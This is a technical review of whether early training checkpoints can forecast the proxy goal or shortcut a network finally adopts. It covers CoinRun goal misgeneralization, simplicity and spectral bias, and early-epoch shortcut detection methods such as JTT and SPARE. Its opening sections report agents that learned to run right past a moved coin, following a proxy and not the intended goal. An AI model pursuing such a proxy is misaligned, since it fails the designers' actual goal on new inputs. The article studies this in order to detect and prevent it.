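# Early training checkpoints as predictors of the proxy a training run finally adopts

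## What does it mean to predict a proxy from an early checkpoint?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In gradient descent, the standard method, developers score the network's outputs with a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are poor. They work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. One step reads

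θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in each parameter, and η for the size of the step. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way, except that the network picks actions in an environment such as a video game, and each update makes the actions that preceded reward more likely. Researchers call such a network an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy.

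During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working model that anyone with the file can load and test. A checkpoint from early in a run may help predict what the finished model will do, in particular which of several possible goals it will follow.

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue or compute. A proxy is a goal or cue that yields nearly the same reward or accuracy as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. There is usually more than one candidate proxy.

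### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test bed. The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available.

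In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. After training, they moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still cleared obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents' skills carry over to the new levels but the goal does not.

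Raw scores can hide the failure because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by computing how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so the coin may still have attracted it slightly.

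"Move right" is also only a guess at the proxy, since "go to the end wall" would fit the same behaviour. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides learning, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the part of the network that acts and the part that evaluates had different proxies.

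### Distinguishing inputs, and why the training score is blind

A distinguishing input is one on which the proxy and the intended goal require different outputs. For the proxy "move right", a level is a distinguishing input if the coin is halfway along, but not if the coin is at the end.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines when a game level distinguishes a proxy from the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best attainable return under the intended goal. In the main example, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is "go to the corner". Moving the cheese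 out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if the only route to the corner runs through the cheese.

A good training score is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows the intended goal rather than the proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the optimum. If training stops within ε of the optimum and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at such a policy. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.001, which is too small to notice on a noisy reward curve. In a setting where a larger share β of the levels is distinguishing, the same policy's shortfall can exceed βC. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, α is zero, so the training reward can't distinguish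 the proxy from the intended goal.

The proof shows only that training can end at the proxy. In the accompanying experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced policies that followed the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough for a large improvement. No single threshold fits all these cases. When two policies score alike, the learning process determines which one training produces. Part of that process is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple functions before complex ones and often instead of them.

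### Why know before the run is over?

The remedy is easy to apply once someone knows which cue the agent follows. Besides the 2% result, a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) showed that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But someone first had to suspect that the cue was position. Many regularities in a game level accompany reward, and designers cannot vary all of them.

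Guessing the proxy without testing the agent does not seem to work well either. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to drive their later choices more than colour did. A designer who had generalized from either result would have varied the wrong feature in the other experiment.

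Abdel Sadek and colleagues test training methods that can find distinguishing levels without anyone having to guess the proxy. An adversary keeps picking levels where the agent's return is far below the best attainable. In the corner maze, these methods led to correct behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. But when the level generator never moved the cheese, the adversary could help only if it could move the cheese by editing levels. The paper also assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Advance warning would still be useful for a cue that no one has thought to vary, especially before the run has used most of its compute.

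### Reliance, as opposed to representation

In classifiers, a proxy is called a shortcut, which is an input feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. The core feature is the one that determines the label in general. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers that recognize objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Such a classifier does well on its training set and on test images of the same kind, but may mistake a hairless cat, with its wrinkled skin, for an elephant.

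Their experiments separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. When a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right less often but stood out much more strongly in the data, networks could still prefer the shortcut. The statistics of the data are therefore not enough to determine which feature a network will prefer, and the preference has to be measured in the model.

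The quantity to measure is reliance, or how much the output depends on a feature. Hermann and colleagues feed the trained model 900 probe inputs that evenly cover all combinations of a shortcut feature and a core feature. They measure how closely the model's decisions match the shortcut alone and subtract how closely they match the core feature alone, which gives a score from −1 to +1. Probes where the two features agree normally cancel out, so the score depends on the distinguishing inputs, where the features disagree. They then subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a correlated shortcut can be rational.

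Reliance on a feature is easy to confuse with representation, which only requires that the feature be present inside the network. The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* analyzed a CoinRun agent that failed only about one in 200 ordinary levels, and found an internal feature that responded to coins. This feature also affected the agent's estimate of success, which once jumped from 95% to 98% when the feature responded to a yellow-brown patch of background beside a wall as if it were a coin. These findings don't show that the agent was pursuing coins, because the same network, when put into levels where the coin has been moved, runs to the right-hand end and collects the coin only if it happens to hit it.

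Intervening on the network gives better evidence of what the agent relies on. *Understanding RL Vision* also describes editing the weights to suppress the agent's feature for buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, so the agent had been using that feature. Making the buzzsaws invisible on screen raised the figure to 32.20%, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Merely finding the feature in a checkpoint would not have shown either of these facts.

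### The prediction problem

Suppose a training run lasts T steps, and D is a set of inputs that distinguish a suspected proxy from the intended goal. For the checkpoint at step t, let pₜ be the share of D on which the model does what the proxy calls for, and gₜ the share on which it does what the intended goal calls for. The difference pₜ − gₜ is a simple measure of reliance on the proxy, ranging from −1 to +1. The problem is to forecast p and g at step T from measurements at an early step t.

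Early in training, the two shares often will not add up to one, because an agent may follow neither goal, as when a half-trained CoinRun agent falls into a pit. Langosco and colleagues therefore count agents that die or get stuck separately from agents that reach the end without the coin, and Brown and Young record the mazes in which an agent reaches neither object within 200 steps. An early checkpoint may be too unskilled to have a measurable goal. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, under which a policy has a goal if its behaviour is more probable under goal-seeking than under a fixed rule from observations to actions. In a small grid world, the test gave a policy that pursued the wrong goal a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, against 0.0674 for one that had memorized a route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

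Between step t and step T, four things can happen.

- The early proxy persists. With the coin fixed at the end of every level, nothing in the reward would push a CoinRun agent off "move right" once it had settled there.
- The intended goal replaces it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed this in a mouse agent that headed for the corner first and for the cheese later.
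- Another proxy replaces it. A CoinRun agent might begin by moving right regardless and later steer for the end wall. Levels with a moved coin would give the same reading before and after, and only something like the permeable wall would expose the switch.
- Several coexist. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal object and then on a second, and the agents went on valuing features of the first object that the second one lacked. The reward changed midway in that experiment, so it is indirect evidence about a single run with a constant reward.

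The simplest forecast is that p and g will have the same values at step T as at step t. Any forecast that reads more into the checkpoint has to be more accurate than this one, and more accurate than a forecast made without a checkpoint, such as that the run will adopt the most available cue.

Prediction is harder when we don't know which proxy to look for. Building the set D requires a candidate proxy, and testing a checkpoint only with moved coins won't show whether it prefers yellow. One response is to test widely, as Brown and Young did when they ran each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. Another is to look for the cue in the network's internals, though this faces the difficulty about representation just described.

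### Two ways of looking ahead

Suppose a team plans the 200-million-step CoinRun run and wants to know beforehand what goal the agent will pursue. It can start the run and test the checkpoint saved at 10 million steps on levels where the coin has been moved. That checkpoint has the same architecture, random starting point and early experience as the final agent, but it has not been through the other 95% of training. Saving it takes very little extra compute, but the real run is already under way by the time it exists.

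Or the team can first do a pilot run, a separate training run that uses less computing, to learn what the full run will do. The pilot might use a smaller network, fewer levels or fewer steps. The team can train this agent to the end of its shorter schedule, test it, and change the levels before the real run begins. But the pilot takes extra computing, and it trains a different network from the one the team means to use, so any forecast also has to assume that both networks would adopt the same proxy.

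## Why do neural networks learn simple functions first?

An early checkpoint is useful for forecasting only if networks learn cues in a regular order. Researchers have found several such orders, one of which can be derived with a short calculation.

### An exactly solvable network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. The network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ and then by a second matrix W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but the paper shows that it changes how the network learns.

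In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) split the training data into modes. Each mode links one pattern of variation in the inputs with one pattern of variation in the correct outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. Formally, the modes come from the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates the bird from the fish. The animal-plant mode is stronger because it accounts for more of the training data.

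For a single mode, the whole network reduces to two numbers: a weight u into the hidden layer and a weight v out of it. Their product a = uv is the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far. The squared error is proportional to (s − uv)², and gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ du/dt = v(s − uv)  and  τ dv/dt = u(s − uv)

where τ sets the time scale and is longer when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other weight. If both start out small and equal, they stay equal, and the product follows

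da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow while a is close to zero, speeds up as a increases, and stops as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the mode reaches half its final size at time

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

Because s is in the denominator, stronger modes come first.

If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final size at about 1.33τ and the weaker one at about 3.45τ. A checkpoint saved at 2τ has 98% of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker. If these were the animal-plant and bird-fish modes, the network at that checkpoint would separate animals from plants but hardly separate birds from fish. The training loss would barely show that there was more to learn, since about 91% of the initial squared error would be gone and the curve would be nearly flat. A second checkpoint at 1.5τ would help a little, because anyone who knew to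 measure the weaker mode would see it grow from 2% to 5% of its final size between the two.

The network learns the modes in stages because it is deep. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with a single weight matrix, every mode approaches its final size at the same rate, so both modes would be about 86% complete at 2τ. Smaller starting weights also lengthen the period in which only the stronger mode is visible. With a starting value of one millionth, the deep network's two half-way times move to about 2.5τ and 6.9τ.

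The exact solution assumes that the inputs are whitened (rescaled to be uncorrelated and vary equally) and that the initial weights are small and balanced between layers. Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximated linear networks with ordinary small random weights and a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network was probably "problem dependent". Theorists still use linear networks to study how depth affects learning, as in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025).

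The linear theory explains why a network learns some distinctions before others, but under the assumptions above it doesn't explain why a network learns one cue before another cue for the same distinction. A classifier with one yes-or-no output has an input-output correlation matrix with a single row, and a single-row matrix has only one mode. That mode combines every cue in proportion to its correlation with the label, so the network learns a shortcut and a core feature together, even if one predicts the label much better. Explaining why it learns one of them first requires nonlinearity or inputs that vary unequally.

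### The constant answer comes before any feature

In many networks the strongest mode involves no feature. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, added bias terms to the linear model. A bias term is an adjustable constant that a layer adds regardless of the input, so it works like an extra input that always equals 1. They prove that, for data with a certain symmetry, the strongest mode is the one that links this constant input to the average output. The network therefore first learns the best constant answer, which for squared error is the average of the correct outputs. If 80% of the training images show land birds, the early network gives "land bird" a score of about 0.8 on every image.

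Rubruck and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, went through the same phase when trained on handwritten digits, and they report similar results with photographs. People who learned a version of the task over three days made similar errors early on. Removing the bias terms eliminated the phase in linear networks but not in convolutional ones, because ordinary images have enough in common to act as a constant input. The researchers tested this explanation by placing each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that the classes shared nothing. The convolutional network without bias terms then no longer went through the constant-answer phase.

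A checkpoint from this phase can give a badly misleading score. Suppose the test set D consists of water birds photographed on land, and the suspected shortcut is the background. A model that answers "land bird" for every input matches the shortcut's prediction on all of D, so pₜ is 1, gₜ is 0 and the measured reliance on the background is the maximum of +1, even though the background has no effect on the output. Adding an equal number of land birds on water brings the score to zero. It is worth checking that the checkpoint's outputs vary between inputs before interpreting any score.

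### What image classifiers pick up first

Real classifiers are nonlinear, and the evidence about them is experimental. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. They trained networks on four two-class tasks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and repeated every run ten times.

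Comparing accuracies would not have been enough, since two classifiers can both be right 75% of the time and be right about different inputs. They used mutual information instead, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the label. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y | L)

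where the last term is what F still tells us about Y once we know L. Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives a share. They calculated it at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, and compared it with the share for a control that had the same information about the label but made its errors at random.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random control |
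|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Photographs, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Photographs, first or last five classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic data, a linear rule plus a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier explains almost all of the early improvement. That seems slightly overstated, because the classifier leaves a fifth to a quarter of the improvement unexplained in every task. In the third task, many linear classifiers do about equally well, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's own outputs, which makes agreement easier. Still, the gap between the linear classifier and the control is large in three of the four tasks.

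They also looked beyond the linear stage, using an 18-layer network that passed 90% accuracy on the third task. They used small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers as stand-ins for simpler functions. These explained shares of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 at the corresponding points in training, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random controls. The stages were less cleanly separated than the linear one, and the researchers say the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

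These measurements all use ordinary test inputs. In a small demonstration by the same researchers, a network agrees closely with a linear classifier on its data after a few hundred steps, but its decision boundary is strongly curved elsewhere. So even when a linear rule explains an early checkpoint's test performance, the checkpoint may not follow that rule on distinguishing inputs, which training data rarely cover.

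Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, describe the order in which a network learns by the statistics it uses. The lowest-order statistic of a class of images is its average image, followed by the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together, and then by relations among three or more pixels. To find out which statistics a network was using, they built imitations of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The crudest kept only each class's average and covariances. Two others came from image generators and reproduced higher-order relations progressively better. They trained identical networks, from the same starting weights, on the real photographs and on each imitation, and tested all of them on real photographs.

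The network trained on imitations that preserved only averages and covariances matched the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps, or 6,400 images at 128 per step. The networks trained on the two better imitations matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Networks of several designs showed the same pattern, including a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers. So did a network already trained to classify another large image collection, so small random starting weights are not the whole explanation. The comparison uses test accuracy, and two networks with equal accuracy can still classify particular images differently. Refinetti and colleagues left natural language to later work. In language, the corresponding statistics would be the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and so on.

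Functions can also be ordered by frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, while a high-frequency one swings back and forth rapidly. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks trained to fit a sum of sine waves fitted the lower frequencies first, a tendency it calls spectral bias. This happened both when all the waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, which made the lowest-frequency wave the weakest.

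Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain the bias toward simple functions mathematically for very wide networks. They split the target function into components, each with its own rate of convergence. The rate depends on the architecture and the distribution of inputs, not on the component's size in the target. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother components converge faster.

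Later work found the bias outside toy problems. In an experiment in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021), 100 classifiers learned the coarse outline of a two-dimensional boundary first and its fine detail much later. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs measured the bias in modern image classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021). *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), which is about solving differential equations, treats the low-to-high frequency order as well established. It adds that the same order appears with other training algorithms, such as L-BFGS.

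### "Simple" has several meanings

These results are often grouped together as simplicity bias, but they rank features differently. In the sine-wave experiment, the networks learned the slow wave with amplitude 0.1 before the fast wave with amplitude 1. If strength determined the order, as in the two-layer linear network, they would have learned the fast wave first.

Learning a linear function is also different from learning low-order statistics. If two classes of images have the same average but one has much higher contrast, a linear classifier does poorly on them, even though their covariances, which are low-order statistics, clearly differ. Conversely, the best linear function can depend on higher-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line, on two classes of points laid out in rectangles. The neuron first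 separated the classes by their averages, then took account of their covariances, and needed higher-order statistics to find the best line. A designer who ranks cues by whether a linear rule can read them would therefore put these two cases in the opposite order from one who ranks them by which statistics they require.

The word "frequency" can cause a similar confusion. Texture is fine detail, so it occupies high frequencies in the image. Spectral bias concerns the function from image to label, which may still vary smoothly as the texture changes. The finding that networks often rely more on texture than on shape is therefore compatible with spectral bias, though spectral bias alone would not have predicted it. The claim that networks learn the simplest cue first yields a prediction only after someone chooses a measure of simplicity and applies it to the cues in question.

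### Availability and predictivity

Availability is the measure most relevant to shortcuts. In the main experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a linear rule could extract either the shortcut or the core feature, so the two were equally simple by that standard. They differed in amplification, which multiplies the size of a feature's signal in the input.

Nonlinear networks relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias grew with depth, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Linear networks showed little of this bias, which fits the single-mode argument above.

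Hermann and colleagues also derive how availability and predictivity trade off in a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aᵢμᵢ, where aᵢ is the availability of feature i and μᵢ increases with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, the values of μ are about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network favors the less reliable feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

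Images gave similar results. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both indicated the label, a standard image network favoured the circle if it covered four times as many pixels, even when the circle was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, the bird was 99% predictive, but networks used the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made the networks better at classifying birds in mismatched surroundings.

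A forecaster needs to measure availability before training shows which feature the network prefers. Hermann and colleagues can do this when they set the amplification or the size of an object themselves. For natural photographs, they partly infer availability from the outcome, concluding that the background must be more available because the networks overuse it. That inference explains a finished model but could not have predicted it. They also cite a more promising finding from 2020, that when two image features were equally predictive, the trained network usually represented more strongly the one that was easier to decode linearly from the untrained network. The checkpoint at step zero would then already contain some information about which feature the network will represent more strongly, though not yet about which one it will rely on.

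### Order of acquisition and later use

Most of these experiments follow networks through training and record what they learn first. Hermann and colleagues instead measure which feature finished networks rely on. Methods that look for shortcuts in the first epochs (passes through the training data) depend on networks learning the most available cue first. A principle about learning order does not establish that networks keep relying on that cue, so that claim needs separate evidence.

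In the linear network, learning one mode never removes another, so the final network uses every mode learned by the 2τ checkpoint, plus others that the checkpoint has not yet learned. Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar in classifiers. After the first phase, μ levelled off and stayed level even when training continued until the network fitted every training example, which means the network kept getting right what the linear classifier got right.

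By contrast, the weights of the single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied first lined up with the difference between the class averages, then turned away from that direction as the covariances and later the higher-order statistics began to influence training. The neuron's early rule gave way to a better one, so someone who took the early rule as final would have predicted the wrong boundary.

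Larger networks can also abandon the way they first solved a task. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed 50-layer image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes. In the first epoch, many neurons in the early and middle layers came to respond mainly to one class. Over the next three to five epochs, this selectivity fell sharply in those layers but stayed high in the last ones. Disabling the selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in two of the three groups of layers tested. Suppressing selectivity from the start lowered final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch made little difference. The researchers speculate that these neurons provide a crude, nearly linear solution while the network is still close to linear.

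The last two findings about large networks are compatible, because Nakkiran and colleagues compared answers, while Ranadive and colleagues examined the neurons that produce them. A network can change how it reaches its answers on ordinary inputs without changing the answers. A shortcut and a core feature mostly agree on those inputs, so μ would stay constant whether the network had kept an early shortcut or replaced it with the core feature.

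## Can a shortcut be identified from the first epochs of training?

Most training sets contain a few examples where a shortcut and the core feature disagree. If a network learns the shortcut first, it should get those examples wrong early in training and the others right. Several methods use this pattern to find the conflicting examples without labelling them, then train a better classifier on rebalanced data. Their success is the best evidence that the first epochs can reveal a shortcut.

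Researchers usually test these methods on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a background of land or water, and the background is the shortcut. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, because blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. Researchers divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

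### Reading a shortcut from early errors

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) conclude that a shortcut is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit then got only 50% right on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour instead, accuracy stayed near 100% despite the correlation.

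The harmful and harmless cases also looked different during training. When the shortcut was harmful, the loss on examples that followed it fell quickly to almost zero. The loss on examples that conflicted with it rose at first and began to fall only once the other loss was near zero. When the shortcut was harmless, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

Learning from Failure (LfF) exploits this difference by training two networks side by side for the whole run, which on CelebA lasted 50 epochs. The first network is biased on purpose. Its loss on an example is

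(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant, which Nam and colleagues set to 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the usual one (cross-entropy) multiplied by p^q. Examples that the network already gets right therefore count for more than usual, and this strengthens whatever preference it formed early. The second network uses the usual loss, but weights each example by

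W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the second network on that example. If these are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 1, it is about 0.09. The second network thus learns mainly from examples that the biased one finds hard. On CelebA faces that went against the gender shortcut, accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

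In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) got better results with a simpler procedure. Their method, JTT, trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with each listed example repeated 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA. The first network trained for 60 epochs on Waterbirds, where the second could train for up to 300, and for one epoch on CelebA, where the second could train for up to 50.

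The lists included 87.5% of the water birds on land and 94.7% of the blond men. But for most of the listed images, the shortcut gives the right answer. The rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group imply that water birds on water made up a little over half of the Waterbirds list, and blond women about three quarters of the CelebA list. The researchers suspect label imbalance, since only 23% of the birds are water birds and only 15% of the faces have blond hair. If so, the first network still favoured the more common answer, much as in the constant-answer phase that Rubruck and colleagues described. Someone who looked through the CelebA errors might well conclude that the network had trouble with blond hair, and not notice the role of gender.

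The listed images that fit the shortcut still helped the second training. Removing the water birds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. JTT therefore works if the list has a suitable mix of groups, regardless of why the first network made its errors.

### Separating the groups after an epoch or two

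Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, supply a theory of why early outputs separate the groups. They write each input as

x = v_c + v_s + ξ

where v_c is the core feature, v_s the shortcut and ξ random noise. The noise-to-signal ratio of a feature is R = σ/‖v‖, the spread of the noise along that feature divided by the feature's strength. A feature with a small R is easy to learn. The theory covers wide networks with two layers, which behave almost like linear models at the start of training.

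In the first steps, the contribution of each feature to the output grows steadily. For class c the rates are proportional to

core feature: ‖v_c‖² · n_c/n  and  shortcut: ‖v_s‖² · (n_cs − n_c′s)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, n_c is the number in class c, and n_cs and n_c′s are the numbers with the shortcut in class c and in the other class. If the two classes are equal in size and the shortcut is right 95% of the time, the fractions are 0.5 for the core feature and 0.45 for the shortcut. The shortcut then grows faster if ‖v_s‖ is more than about 5% larger than ‖v_c‖. As it grows, the shortcut pushes the outputs for conflicting examples towards the wrong class and away from the outputs for the rest of their own class.

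A second theorem describes the moment when this nearly linear phase ends, at a step T proportional to (d log d)/η, where d is the number of input values and η the learning rate. If the classes are balanced and conflicting examples are rare, the core feature's contribution for an example that follows the shortcut satisfies

|f(v_c)| ≤ √2 · R_s/R_c + small terms

where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut and the core feature. In words, the core feature can contribute at most about 1.4 times the ratio of the shortcut's noisiness to its own. The labels are +1 and −1, so an output that fits the label has a size of about 1. If the shortcut is ten times less noisy than the core feature, the core feature contributes no more than about 0.14. If the two are equally noisy, the limit is 1.41 and rules nothing out.

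The theorem applies at step T, just as the network begins to learn nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues add a plausible argument about the rest of the run, but it isn't part of the proof. Once the shortcut has brought the loss on most examples close to zero, little remains to push the network towards the core feature, and it may memorize the few conflicting examples instead.

SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs, then clusters the examples in each class by their outputs or, on CelebA, by their activations just before the last layer. Training then draws more often from the small clusters, which should contain the examples that conflict with the shortcut. On CelebA, these clusters followed gender more closely than hair colour, while the groups that JTT found followed hair colour.

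The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and after each method. The LfF and JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the SPARE figures come from Yang and colleagues.

| Method | What it reads, and when | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Loss of a deliberately biased network, throughout the run | 72.6% → 78.0% | 47.2% → 77.2% |
| JTT | Errors of an ordinary network, after 60 epochs (Waterbirds) or 1 (CelebA) | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
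| SPARE | Clusters of outputs, after 2 epochs (Waterbirds) or 1 (CelebA) | 62.6% → 91.6% | 47.7% → 90.3% |

Group DRO, a method that needs a group label for every training example, reached 91.4% and 88.9% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. SPARE did about as well without those labels, so an epoch or two of training can separate the groups well enough to correct for the shortcut. But the networks in the table had already been trained on ImageNet, so they could recognize many visual features before the first epoch began. When Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on another set of photographs, the clusters that revealed a shortcut came from epoch 8.

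### Reading a shortcut from the layers

Errors and outputs come from the end of the network. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, look at where inside the network an answer takes shape. At each layer they find the training examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input, and take the most common label among these neighbours as that layer's answer. An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the answer stays the same:

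PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for all i > k }

where f_k(x) is the answer at layer k. Inputs with a low prediction depth are easy for that network. If many inputs have a low depth in a task that ought to be hard, the network may be using a shortcut.

To test this, Murali and colleagues stacked two images, with the core feature below and a shortcut that always matched the label above. The core feature was pictures of clothing, which had a mean depth of 3.9 on their own. When the shortcut was handwritten digits (2.2), the network got only 51% right once the researchers blanked out the digits, which is close to guessing. When the shortcut was photographs of vehicles (6.8), it got 99% right without them. In another experiment, adding a white patch whose position gave away the label reduced the mean depth for Japanese characters from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches got only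 about 8% of the original characters right.

A more realistic test used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. After a single epoch, the prediction depths of the 121-layer network had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two peaks stayed nearly constant for the rest of training, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder cases. Heat maps linked the early layers to drains and other irrelevant marks, which made the peaks there an early warning of the shortcut. By the end of the same run, the network relied on drains, ranking a patient with a collapsed lung above a healthy patient 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, but only 74% of the time otherwise.

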